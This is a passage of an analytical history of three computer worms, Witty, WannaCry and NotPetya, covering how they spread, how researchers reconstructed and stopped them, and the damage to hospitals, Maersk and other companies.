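Weaver and Ellis (2004) report in *Analyzing the Attacker* that the security firm eEye discovered the flaw on 8 March and told ISS, which released corrected versions the next day. The release notes for BlackICE, one of the affected products, did not mention a security repair, so customers had no particular reason to update quickly. CAIDA dates the corrected versions to 18 March, perhaps because eEye and ISS did not announce the flaw until then. Schneier (2004) estimates in *The Witty Worm* that the worm appeared about 36 hours after the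 announcement.

Witty was released sooner after the publication of the flaw it exploited than any other worm that Shannon and Moore knew of. Its victims had taken the trouble to install a firewall, while many victims of earlier worms had hardly known what software they were running. Shannon and Moore concluded that if even Witty's victims could not patch in time, a security model that depends on users installing patches "is not viable".

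Weaver and Ellis considered several explanations for how quickly the worm's author had worked. The author might have found the flaw independently, but would then have had little reason to wait until a patch existed. The author could also have worked backward from the 9 March patch, although nothing public suggested that it repaired a flaw. An insider at ISS or eEye, or someone reading the companies' messages, would have had over a week to prepare. Otherwise, the author had built most of the worm in advance or worked fast, which Weaver and Ellis thought a skilled programmer could plausibly have done.

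They doubted that someone with a ready-made worm would have used it only to destroy data, because controlling the machines would have been more useful. That objection is weak if the worm's author wanted to hurt ISS or its customers, a motive they also considered.

### A little damage at a time

An infected machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm to random addresses. The worm then picked one of eight disk numbers at random and, if the machine had a disk with that number, overwrote a random 64-kilobyte block of it. The worm repeated this cycle until someone restarted the machine or the damage crashed it.

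On a machine with one disk, seven rounds in eight did no damage, so the worm sent an average of 160,000 copies of itself for each block it overwrote. About one Internet address in 358,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine. If every copy had arrived, the worm would have overwritten only two or three blocks for each new machine it infected early in the outbreak. Congested networks dropped many copies, so the real number was probably closer to ten. If the disk held 40 gigabytes, ten blocks would be about 1/60,000 of it, and most of them would not have contained anything the machine needed to keep running.

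### Why the worm did not burn out first

According to HITB's *witty extinction*, Witty disproved a basic tenet of worm writing by showing that a worm can destroy its hosts and still spread far. Many people had believed this was impossible.

The belief is correct for a worm that disables each machine at once. In general, the outcome depends on how many others an infected machine infects before it stops working. Call this number *R*, measured early on, when nearly all vulnerable machines are still uninfected. By Shannon and Moore's estimate, Witty's machines averaged about 970 copies a second at the peak. At that rate each would have found a new victim about every six minutes, so *R* is a machine's average working life divided by six minutes. The outbreak dies out if *R* is below 1. If *R* is above 1, the share *z* of vulnerable machines that the worm eventually infects satisfies

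*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

This assumes all machines were equally fast, which they were not, but it shows roughly how quickly the payload would have had to work to stop the spread.

| Average working life after infection | *R* | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.8 | Outbreak dies out |
| 10 minutes | 1.6 | 66% |
| 15 minutes | 2.4 | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 4.9 | 99% |
| 17 hours | about 170 | Practically all |

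The last row is closest to Witty. Half of Witty's infected machines were still active after twelve hours, which implies an average life of about 17 hours if they dropped out at a steady rate. Filtering and repairs accounted for some of the losses, so the payload alone would have taken longer to disable half the machines. Witty died out faster than earlier worms, but only after it had infected nearly every machine it could reach. Weaver and Ellis judged that the payload had not significantly slowed the spread.

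In *Witty once more*, a post for the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2004) suspected that the count of 12,000 infected machines was too low because many had corrupted themselves almost instantly, before they could be seen. But each machine sent 20,000 copies of the worm before it first touched a disk, and CAIDA's telescope, which covered 1/256 of all addresses, should have received about 78 of them. Even with heavy losses on the way, few machines can have crashed too early to be noticed. Mikko's other reason is harder to dismiss, because some infected machines were behind additional firewalls that may have blocked their outgoing traffic.

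### A small population

About a sixth as many machines were vulnerable to Witty as to Slammer. People who used uncommon software had thought they were fairly safe from worms, and earlier experience supported that belief. Schneier called Scalper and Slapper, two earlier worms that also attacked small populations of machines, "glacially slow".

A worm takes longer to spread through a smaller vulnerable population, but a worm that scans fast enough can still infect most of it in a short time. The equation used for Slammer, with 12,000 vulnerable machines and 970 scans a second, predicts that Witty would have infected 90 percent of them in about 70 minutes from a single starting machine. Weaver and Ellis estimated less than two hours. If the equation starts from the 160 infected machines that Shannon and Moore observed after 30 seconds, it predicts about 40 minutes, which is close to what happened.

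With only 1,200 vulnerable machines, the same calculation gives nine and a half hours. A worm released at the same time on Friday evening would have finished at about six on Saturday morning, before most administrators had looked at their machines.

Witty could harm only machines with ISS's software, and their small number limited the total damage. Schneier thought it would have been the most damaging worm yet if it had used common Windows flaws. But being one of only 12,000 gave an individual owner of the software almost no protection.

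A programming error in Witty also protected some vulnerable machines. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) found that the way the worm built addresses from random numbers left out 10 percent of all Internet addresses. Judging by the infection rate elsewhere, about 1,300 vulnerable machines had such addresses. The researchers still saw infections from 404 of the omitted addresses, possibly because some machines were monitoring other machines' traffic or had changed address. This suggests that the error spared around 900 machines.

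### Reconstructing the outbreak

Kumar and colleagues also used Witty's random numbers to reconstruct much of what the worm had done. They worked from recordings of its first 75 minutes made by two network telescopes of equal size, one run by CAIDA and the other by the University of Wisconsin. CAIDA's recording contained 45.5 million packets, the messages that carry data over a network. Wisconsin's recording kept one packet in ten and contained 4.1 million.

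Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that calculates each number from the one before. Anyone who knows a formula like Witty's and has one complete number can work out the whole sequence, forward and backward. The researchers knew the formula from the worm's code, but each packet revealed only parts of four consecutive numbers. They therefore tried all 65,536 possibilities for the missing part of the first number. They always found exactly one that matched the rest of the packet, so a single recorded packet was enough to locate a machine's place in the sequence.

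From there they could work out what the machine had done while no telescope was watching:

- The distance in the sequence between two recorded packets showed how many copies the machine had sent in the meantime, and so how fast it was sending.
- Breaks in the pattern showed when the worm had tried to write to a disk and whether it had found one. Of 100 machines examined this way, 52 had a single disk.
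- After each successful attempt to open a disk, the worm restarted its sequence from a clock that counted the time since the machine was switched on. This revealed when the owner had last restarted it.
- The full list of copies a machine had sent could be compared with the times at which new victims appeared, to find the likely source of each infection.

The two telescopes gave closely matching sending speeds for about 99 percent of the machines both recorded. The method also showed that CAIDA's connection had filled up after about 800 seconds, and that its telescope then missed nearly 30 percent of the traffic addressed to it.

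Wei and Mirkovic (2008), in *Correcting Congestion-Based Error in Network Telescope's Observations of Worm Dynamics*, accept that this kind of reconstruction is more accurate than their own method, which estimates losses from traffic alone. They point out that reconstruction requires a copy of the worm's code, works only if the worm uses this simple type of formula, and may fail if the telescope loses too many packets.

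### Patient zero

One machine's packets did not fit the formula. They were all the same length, and the second half of each destination address repeated the first half. The machine appeared near the start of the recording, after the worm had begun to spread. Kumar and colleagues concluded that it was patient zero, running a separate program that the worm's author had used to launch the worm. To their knowledge, nobody had identified patient zero in a major worm outbreak before. They thought the author had left the program running by mistake. The machine's address belonged to a European retail Internet provider, and the researchers passed it to law enforcement.

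Kumar and colleagues also speculated that the worm's author might have been an ISS insider, because the author knew where the military used ISS's software and seemed to have known about the flaw early. Of 135 infected machines at one US military installation, 110 had appeared within ten seconds of the start, much too quickly for random scanning to have found them. Weaver and Ellis had earlier suggested that the worm's author already controlled the first machines. The reconstruction showed those machines running the ordinary worm, so Kumar and colleagues concluded that the author had started with a list of vulnerable machines. eWeek's *Report Says Military Computers Helped Spread Witty Worm* (2005) reports that an ISS spokesman declined to comment.

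Errata Security (2014) argues that there was no list. Some ISS products monitored all the traffic on a network, so a packet addressed to any machine there could infect them. The installation was an Army base that ran such sensors for the rest of the Army, whose networks covered a large share of all Internet addresses. A few packets sent at random could easily have infected one of these sensors.

The evidence for this is the padding in the worm's packets. Witty filled out its packets with whatever was in the machine's memory, and the next machine passed some of that padding on, so later copies carried traces of earlier ones. A list of a hundred starting machines should have produced about a hundred different patterns of padding, but Errata Security found two.

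Kumar and colleagues had considered and rejected the sensor explanation because many of the machines had begun scanning before any worm packet could have reached their own block of addresses. But according to Errata Security, the Army used addresses from this base for sensors at other bases. If so, those sensors were watching traffic elsewhere, and the researchers had checked the wrong block.

They also thought that patient zero's odd packets could not have started the outbreak, because no infected machine had an address with two matching halves. But a sensor could be infected without having such an address, as long as it was monitoring one. An accidental infection of Army sensors therefore seems more likely than the use of a list. Without the list, the case for an insider depends mainly on how quickly the worm appeared, and a fast or well-prepared outsider could have been that quick too.

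Patient zero's address was the strongest lead, but it identified only an Internet connection. To identify a person, investigators would have needed the provider's records and then evidence of who controlled the computer. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that a worm's author can work through a chain of other people's compromised machines, in which case patient zero's owner would be another victim. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Analysis of the Witty Worm* (2005) quoted a warning that with a savvy attacker, finding patient zero "can be almost useless for law enforcement purposes". Ten years after the release, Errata Security still referred to the worm's author only as "the hacker".

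## WannaCry, 2017

Unlike Witty, WannaCry exploited a flaw in Windows itself, in its file-sharing component, and carried ransomware. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Its victims included British hospitals, Russia's Interior Ministry and Brazilian tax offices. Researchers soon found signs of a link to a hacking group associated with North Korea.

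### A stolen exploit

The worm's author did not have to discover the flaw. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit for it, EternalBlue, and had used it for more than five years. In the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, former employees who spoke anonymously recalled that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that the agency should tell Microsoft. The agency kept it secret, and one former employee compared using EternalBlue to "fishing with dynamite".

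Then someone stole the exploit. The NSA learned of the theft and warned Microsoft, which published a patch on 14 March 2017. In mid-April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put EternalBlue and other NSA tools online. Security specialists spent a day testing the tools on machines that lacked the latest updates and warning Windows users about them. Late that evening Microsoft announced it had patched most of the flaws a month earlier, as Fortune (2017) reported.

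The Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue as a working tool that anyone could download and even a novice could use. Building an exploit from only a description of the flaw would have taken time and skill. WannaCry already existed as ordinary ransomware. Someone combined it with EternalBlue, and the resulting worm appeared about four weeks after the leak.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling flaws. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, he compared the theft to the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as the NSA's deputy director, said disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, thought the warning to Microsoft had worked but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw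 was.

An earlier warning to Microsoft would probably have helped. Many organisations failed to install the patch within two months, but more would have installed it given several years. If the warning had come later, the Shadow Brokers might have published the exploit before Microsoft had a patch, which could have been disastrous because even careful administrators would have been exposed.

### Six hours on a Friday

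WannaCry began to spread at about 9 a.m. British time on Friday 12 May. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Kryptos Logic, had taken that week off. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), a post on his blog MalwareTech, gives his account of the day. He came back from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. and found reports of attacks on hospitals across the country. He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine and noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered web address, which he then registered.

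Registering the address was routine for Hutchins, who had registered several thousand like it in the previous year. Malware often contacts an address to receive instructions, and whoever owns the address can count the infected machines and help warn their owners.

Hutchins did not yet know what registering the address had done. Early that evening, a colleague examined the code and told him that by registering it, he had set off the encryption. Another researcher had just reported the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm again to find out who was right. Nothing happened while it could reach the address, but when he blocked the connection, it encrypted his test files.

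Each new copy of WannaCry began by trying to contact the address. It quit if it got an answer, and otherwise went on to encrypt the machine's files and look for other machines to infect. Hutchins thinks this check was a botched attempt to hinder researchers, though some people took it for a deliberate kill switch. Researchers often study malware on isolated machines that answer every web request, even one for an address that does not exist, so an answer from an unregistered address would have been a sign that the worm was running on such a machine. Once Hutchins owned the address, every copy that could reach it got an answer and quit.

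The National Audit Office dates the kill switch to the evening, but it probably took effect earlier. Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, told Congress that the firm had found the check at about 10 a.m. Eastern time, or 3 p.m. in Britain. That fits Hutchins's account that he registered the address in the afternoon but understood its effect only in the evening. If so, the worm had spread freely for about six hours. NHS England, which runs England's National Health Service (NHS), declared a major incident at 4 p.m., probably after the worst of the spread.

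### What the kill switch did and did not stop

Registering the address stopped new copies from encrypting files or spreading, but it didn't help people whose files WannaCry had already encrypted. Copies already running had passed the check and could keep scanning for up to 24 hours. They still infected other vulnerable machines they reached, but the new copies then quit. The owners of those machines saw nothing wrong and might leave them unpatched and vulnerable to the next worm.

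Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), published two weeks after the outbreak, estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand machines before the kill switch took effect and infected another 2 to 3 million afterwards without encrypting them. Neino gave higher figures in June. He thought the worm might have affected 1 to 2 million machines before the kill switch, and that the attempts Kryptos Logic had blocked since could have affected at least 10 to 15 million.

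On either set of figures, more than 80 percent of the machines came after the switch was activated. But both sets are rough and come from the firm that ran the switch. The firm counted connections from about 727,000 Internet addresses in two weeks. An office can share one address, and a single machine can use several in turn, so the number of machines could be well above or below that count.

The switch was also fragile, because a copy of WannaCry became destructive when it got no answer from its address. Attackers repeatedly flooded Kryptos Logic's servers with traffic, and if they had knocked the address offline, new infections would have started encrypting files again. Administrators normally block addresses that malware contacts, but blocking this one left their own machines exposed. DShield, a security monitoring site, told them to make sure their networks could reach the address.

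Other people soon released altered versions. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes one that used a different address, which the company registered on 15 May. Removing the check would have been easy, and Kryptos Logic suspected that whoever made these versions had left it in for researchers to find. Broken versions of the worm circulated for years, and Sophos recorded more than 4.3 million attacks in August 2019.

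Kryptos Logic objects to calling Hutchins an accidental hero, since looking for such addresses was his job. His skill explains why someone registered this one so quickly. But it was luck that the worm contained a check that an outsider could use to stop it, and that it spread fairly slowly. If WannaCry had spread as fast as Slammer, it would have encrypted the files on nearly every machine it could reach long before Hutchins got back from lunch.

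### Unpatched hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances, and mental health and community services (the National Audit Office first said 81 and later corrected the figure). The worm locked staff out of devices at 34 of the disrupted trusts and at 595 general practices.

NHS England did not class the other 46 trusts, more than half of those affected, as infected. They lost services mainly because some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, having received no central advice in time, and others depended on records or test results from an infected trust.

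Every infected NHS organisation had Windows machines that were either unpatched or too old to receive patches. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, for which the March patch was available. About 5 percent of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported. Some of this equipment was medical devices, such as MRI scanners, that hospitals could not update themselves.

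NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install that patch. It could not order them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Trusts tended to overestimate how ready they were and generally had not identified cyber-security as a risk to patients.

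A properly managed firewall would have protected even an organisation with unpatched computers. Amyas Morse, the head of the National Audit Office, said that the NHS could have prevented the attack by "following basic IT security best practice".

Poor practice does not explain why the worm hit some trusts and not others. All the infected trusts had unpatched machines, because the worm used a flaw that had a patch and could only infect machines without it. Nobody had collected information on how many of the other trusts also had unpatched machines, but the inspections suggest that most did. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, although infected trusts tended to be larger. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in two NHS regions, the North and the Midlands and East. NHS England believes that the worm reached these regions early in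 the day, before the kill switch took effect, and many trusts elsewhere may therefore have escaped by luck.

The response to WannaCry had some of the same problems as the response to the Morris worm. The department had a plan for a cyber attack but had never tested it locally, and trusts reported the attack to whichever body they thought of, including the police. Many trusts could not receive email, because the worm had infected their systems or they had switched them off. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. Patching sped up once the danger was obvious, and by Sunday evening 44 percent of general practices had installed the necessary patches.

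### The harm to patients

Staff at infected trusts could not open patient records or send test results to general practitioners. The worm infected only 1 percent of diagnostic equipment, or 1,220 pieces, but hospitals disconnected other equipment to protect it. Five trusts had to send ambulances elsewhere. One of them runs the Royal London Hospital, a major trauma centre. Two hospitals were still diverting patients the following Tuesday.

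NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. That total includes follow-up outpatient appointments, which NHS England did not count but estimated from the usual ratio of follow-up to first appointments. The cancellations affected at least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer.

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, used hospital records to measure the effect more directly. They compared infected trusts with the others during the week of the attack, and both with other weeks that spring. Across England as a whole, hospital activity was not clearly different from normal. Infected trusts showed a clear effect:

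| Measure | Change at infected trusts |
|---|---|
| Emergency admissions | 4% lower |
| Planned admissions | 9% lower |
| Visits to emergency departments | 6% lower |
| Outpatient cancellations | About 13,500 more |

The comparison may understate the harm, because the uninfected group apparently included the 46 trusts that had lost services without being classed as infected. Including them would make the gap between the two groups look smaller.

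The researchers found no significant change in deaths in emergency departments, either nationally or at infected trusts. England recorded 310 such deaths that week, slightly below the weekly average of about 324 for April to June. But numbers this small vary a lot from week to week. The estimated national effect was 11 fewer deaths than in a normal week, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48 fewer to 27 more, so the researchers could not have detected a dozen extra deaths.

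The study also could not measure complications, or the effect months later of a delayed cancer appointment. Trusts reported no harm to patients, but some harm may have gone unrecognised or unreported. The evidence makes a large rise in emergency department deaths unlikely, but it cannot show that nobody died because of the worm.

### What it cost

Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost activity at infected trusts at £5.9 million. Lost admissions accounted for £4 million of this, cancelled outpatient appointments for £1.3 million and fewer emergency visits for £0.6 million. They calculated that the figure would have been about £35 million if the worm had affected every trust as badly.

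The Department of Health estimated the cost at £92 million. About £19 million of that was for lost care, which the department calculated by assuming that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of all NHS services. Almost all the rest was for restoring data and systems, a cost that Ghafur and colleagues did not count.

Neither figure is a record of what the NHS spent, and most infected trusts could not estimate their own costs. Barts Health, which runs the Royal London, was an exception and put its costs at about £4.8 million, including lost income and the specialists it hired. That is nearly as much as the £5.9 million estimated for all the infected trusts, which suggests that a total based only on lost activity is much too low.

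### A ransom that few people paid

The Department of Health, NHS England and the National Crime Agency said that no NHS organisation had paid the ransom. Few victims elsewhere paid either. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* reports 327 payments by 14 June 2017, or about one for every 600 infected computers if the worm infected 200,000. The security company Adaptive Security says the attackers collected about $143,000 worldwide, which would be about $440 per payment.

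Experts advised against paying because they knew of no victim who had recovered their files that way. WannaCry directed victims to a handful of shared payment addresses, so even operators who intended to restore the files would have struggled to match each payment to a machine and send the right key.

Researchers released free recovery tools, but these worked only on some versions of Windows, and only if nobody had restarted the machine since the infection. Restarting, which had been the first step in removing Slammer, could therefore destroy a WannaCry victim's best chance of recovering files without a backup.

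## NotPetya, 2017

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, about six weeks after WannaCry, and used the same stolen exploit. It started from one country's tax software and spread through the private networks of companies that used the software, whereas WannaCry had searched the whole Internet for victims.

The attackers released NotPetya through M.E.Doc, an accounting program made by a Ukrainian firm. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), a case study from Columbia University, reports that about a million businesses, or 80 percent of those in Ukraine, used the program to pay their taxes. The attackers broke into the firm's systems and sent its customers a malicious update, which their machines installed automatically. ESET (2017), a security company that investigated the outbreak, found a back door on the firm's update server. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017) describes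 another inside M.E.Doc itself, which the attackers could hardly have added without the program's source code.

Installing updates promptly is the usual defence against worms, but it was how NotPetya's first victims became infected.

### Why patched machines fell too

Inside a company, NotPetya used the stolen exploit against machines that lacked Microsoft's March patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of each infected machine and used them to log in to others. The patch did not block logins with valid passwords, so a company could patch every machine but one and still lose the rest if an administrator's password was in the unpatched machine's memory.

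Something like this happened at Maersk, the Danish shipping company, which had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odesa. Maersk's technology chief, Adam Banks, said in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019) that the company had patched against the exploit. But the day before the outbreak, an administrator with control over the network had logged in to the Odesa computer to make an inventory, and that administrator's login was the first one the worm stole.

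According to Banks, NotPetya infected 55,000 of Maersk's computers and 7,000 of its servers within seven minutes, by which point it had "basically [run] out of things to infect". If it started from one machine, the number of infected machines would have doubled every 26 seconds on average. Banks guessed that the worm would have reached only 400 to 500 machines if Maersk had granted administrator privileges for limited periods, as a payments company where he once worked did.

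Steinberg and colleagues describe Maersk's security less favorably. Some of its servers ran Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported, and its technology managers had warned about poor patching and a lack of barriers between parts of the network. They had planned and budgeted a redesign, but it did not count toward their bonuses and nobody carried it out. Banks may still be right that most machines had the patch, because the worm could enter patched machines with stolen passwords. The lack of barriers then let it spread from Odesa to the rest of the company.

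Other foreign companies caught NotPetya in a similar way. ESET found that they had private network connections to branches or business partners in Ukraine. A firewall that blocked attacks from the public Internet would have protected British hospitals from WannaCry, but it was little help against a worm arriving from a company's own branch.

### A wiper with a ransom note

NotPetya replaced the code that starts a computer, encrypted the disk while displaying what looked like a routine disk check, and then demanded money. Much of this came from Petya, an existing ransomware program, but the attackers had changed the code so that paying was useless. ESET found that they could not supply a working key. Even if they could have, the victim could not have typed it in, because it contained characters that the ransom screen did not accept.

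The attackers' history makes it unlikely that a programming mistake broke NotPetya's ransom system. ESET attributes NotPetya to a group it calls TeleBots, which had attacked Ukrainian financial institutions in December 2016 with a program that overwrote files. In a second wave that month, the group added a ransom demand of 222 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000. ESET thought the sum was so high that the group probably did not expect payment. NotPetya searched for nearly the same types of file as the December program.

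The attackers could not undo NotPetya's encryption. Banks recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that Microsoft managed to break it, but only one machine at a time, which was too slow for a company with tens of thousands of encrypted computers. NotPetya was therefore a wiper in practice for a victim of Maersk's size, though the owner of a single machine might have recovered some data.

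### Ten days at Maersk

Maersk managed 76 ports and 800 ships, which carried nearly a fifth of the world's shipping. NotPetya paralysed 17 of the ports, though the ships sailed normally. Crane operators could not load or unload, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. Chief executive Søren Skou told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). The company's terminal in Los Angeles stayed closed until 1 July.

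Maersk's staff disconnected the global network, which took about two hours according to Steinberg and colleagues and six to eight according to Banks. Either way, the worm had finished spreading long before they were done. When a support team checked the 3,492 computers at the Copenhagen headquarters, eight were working.

Maersk could not take bookings through its usual systems, so employees took orders by WhatsApp and private email and kept records on paper. Port authorities let the company move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the forms afterward. Banks credits this with getting 95 percent of containers to their destinations on time, and thinks the authorities agreed because Maersk had been open about the attack.

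Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 computers and 2,500 applications in ten days (Paganini, *Maersk chair revealed its company reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 Servers*, 2018). He thought such a job would normally take six months. Banks said that IBM and the consultancy Deloitte provided 10,000 extra people. Maersk planned to send each office a clean copy of its software on USB sticks but could not find enough sticks in the shops, so it sent the software to the local offices of Deloitte, IBM and Microsoft for copying.

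Reinstalling the machines took ten days. Skou said business was back to normal after two weeks, while Steinberg and colleagues put full recovery at nearly two months and Banks put it at three months.

### The copy that was offline

Maersk kept most of its data because NotPetya attacked Windows, and the company's mainframes, Linux machines and central storage escaped. Staff had backups to restore from, but the index of those backups was on an infected server. The worm had also destroyed the directory, which recorded which users and machines belonged to the network and what each was allowed to do. Without the directory, staff had no easy way to use the backups.

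About 150 servers held copies of the directory. Maersk could restore a failed server from the others, but it had not planned for losing all of them at once. Andy Powell, who became the company's security chief a year later, said in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), "We thought we had nothing to restart the network with."

One copy survived in West Africa because a power cut had taken its server offline before the worm could reach it. Steinberg and colleagues place the server in Ghana. They say the office's connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain. Banks and Powell both say the server was in Lagos, Nigeria, and Banks says the company jet collected it there. Banks led the recovery, which favours Lagos. But he was speaking eight years later,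 and a handover in Nigeria could have caused the confusion.

Sources also disagree about what would have happened without that copy. Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* reports that Powell called it the only reason Maersk could recover. Banks said only that the copy saved as much as four weeks. Banks's version is more convincing because the data backups still existed and staff could have rebuilt the directory by hand, though this would have meant recreating the accounts and permissions of tens of thousands of people.

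Maersk told investors that the attack would cost up to $300 million, with the worst disruption lasting about two weeks. At the same weekly rate, another four weeks of disruption would have added up to $600 million. Some of the original cost was for rebuilding systems and would not have recurred, but customers might have left for other shipping companies.

Even with the surviving copy, restoring the directory took nine days. Powell's main advice afterward was to keep backups offline, since a worm that spreads through a company's network can destroy any backup connected to it.

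### What the victims lost

Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (*Wired*, 2018) lists losses for six large companies. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) has its own list of eight, compiled from company filings and news reports. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Company | Greenberg | Crosignani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (medicines) | 870 | 670 |
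| FedEx (deliveries) | 400 | 400 |
| Saint-Gobain (building materials) | 384 | Not listed |
| Maersk (shipping) | 300 | 300 |
| Mondelez (food) | 188 | 180 |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | 129 | 117 |
| Nuance (dictation software) | Not listed | 92 |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | Not listed | 43 |
| WPP (advertising) | Not listed | 15 |
| Total | 2,271 | 1,817 |

The lower figure for Merck covers only 2017. Merck reported that the attack cost it $260 million in sales that year and another $150 million in 2018. It also borrowed doses of a cancer-preventing vaccine from the US government's stockpile for children and replaced them the following year. Customers of TNT Express, FedEx's European subsidiary, still faced delays six weeks after the attack.

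Maersk's loss is especially uncertain. Steinberg and colleagues report that Maersk staff suspected the public figure was too low. In 2019 Banks put lost revenue at $350 million. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he said in a 2025 talk that the attack and recovery cost $700 million, excluding lost revenue. Together these figures would be more than three times the loss Maersk reported to investors.

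The familiar figure of $10 billion in worldwide damage comes from a White House assessment. Greenberg reported that Tom Bossert, President Trump's former homeland security adviser, confirmed the figure to him. Neither Greenberg nor Steinberg and colleagues give a breakdown, so readers cannot check what the assessment counted.

The losses in the table total about $2.4 billion, using the higher figure for each company. The rest of the $10 billion estimate, $7.6 billion, would have to come mostly from victims that published no loss figures, including Ukrainian businesses and public bodies. Powell believed that NotPetya had damaged about 600 companies, and that two in the United States had suffered more than Maersk without saying so. Banks spoke of 7,000 companies. The $7.6 billion would average about $13 million per company on Powell's count and $1.1 million on Banks's. Neither average is implausible,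 so $10 billion may be roughly right, but it is an official estimate with no published calculation.

### Losses passed on to customers

Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board, studied how much NotPetya cost companies it never infected. They used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of eight infected companies, then compared each one's profits with those of similar companies with no such connection.

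Their example is a pair of American medical equipment makers of similar size. One ships its goods with Maersk, and the other uses a different line that escaped the worm. Economic conditions and demand for medical equipment should affect both in much the same way, so if the Maersk customer's profits fall further after June 2017, the worm is a likely reason. The estimated effect is

effect = (change in the customer's profitability) − (change in the similar company's profitability)

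Profitability here means earnings before interest and taxes as a share of total assets. If it fell from 6 to 4 percent at the Maersk customer and from 6 to 5.3 percent at the other company, the estimated effect would be −2 − (−0.7) = −1.3 percentage points.

The researchers also found that effect for customers, using yearly data from 2014 to 2018 and comparing companies in the same country, industry and size group. The drop is large, since the typical company in the sample earned the equivalent of about 5 percent of its assets. Other ways of choosing the comparison group gave drops of between 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points. Suppliers showed no clear effect, perhaps because they could still deliver or could sell to someone else. The researchers found none among the customers' own customers.

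The damage was concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry lost no profit on average. Affected customers generally used up cash and borrowed more from banks, at higher interest rates, which let them maintain investment and employment. They were also more likely than similar companies to find new suppliers and to stop buying from those NotPetya had hit.

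Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times the $1.8 billion lost by the eight companies. They call this a conservative estimate. The peer-reviewed version, *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), also reports the four-fold ratio.

The dollar amount is uncertain. The 1.3-point drop has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. The method may also overstate the world's net loss. If a Maersk customer lost sales to a rival in the comparison group, the rival's gain would make the customer's loss look bigger, even though the sales had only moved between companies. But the researchers left out victims in Ukraine and all private companies and hospitals. If some of the comparison companies depended on those victims, the effect on customers would look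 smaller than it was.

Adding the $7.3 billion to the direct losses gives $9.1 billion, but this does not confirm the White House figure. The study covers the customers of only eight companies, and nobody has shown that the White House counted customers' losses.

### Insurers and the war exclusion

Several insurers argued that NotPetya was a hostile or warlike act by a government, which many property policies exclude. Mondelez sued its insurer Zurich in 2018 for refusing a claim of over $100 million, and the two settled in 2022.

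Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, well above either figure in the table. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The appeals court held that the war exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that an attack on accounting software did not meet that condition. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

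### Whether the attackers meant it to spread worldwide

Crosignani and colleagues attribute NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, whose officers the United States later indicted, and describe the spread beyond Ukraine as inadvertent. ESET attributes the worm to a group it calls TeleBots, which it declines to link to any government. Within days of the outbreak, ESET concluded that the worm's creators had underestimated how far it would spread. ESET's *New TeleBots backdoor* (2018) called the large companies hit worldwide "most probably" unintended collateral damage.

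NotPetya's design supports this view. The attackers released it through software that hardly anyone outside Ukraine needed, and it used the stolen exploit only against machines on the local network. Attackers who wanted victims everywhere could have made it scan the whole Internet, as WannaCry did. NotPetya also infected two large Russian state companies, Rosneft and Gazprom, which a Russian agency would presumably have wanted to spare.

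Steinberg and colleagues argue that Russia also targeted foreign companies, to punish them for doing business in Ukraine and deter others from doing so. M.E.Doc was a good way to reach these companies because any company paying taxes in Ukraine was likely to have it. But they cite no order or internal document that shows this aim, and this aim would not explain why anyone wanted to stop cranes in Los Angeles.

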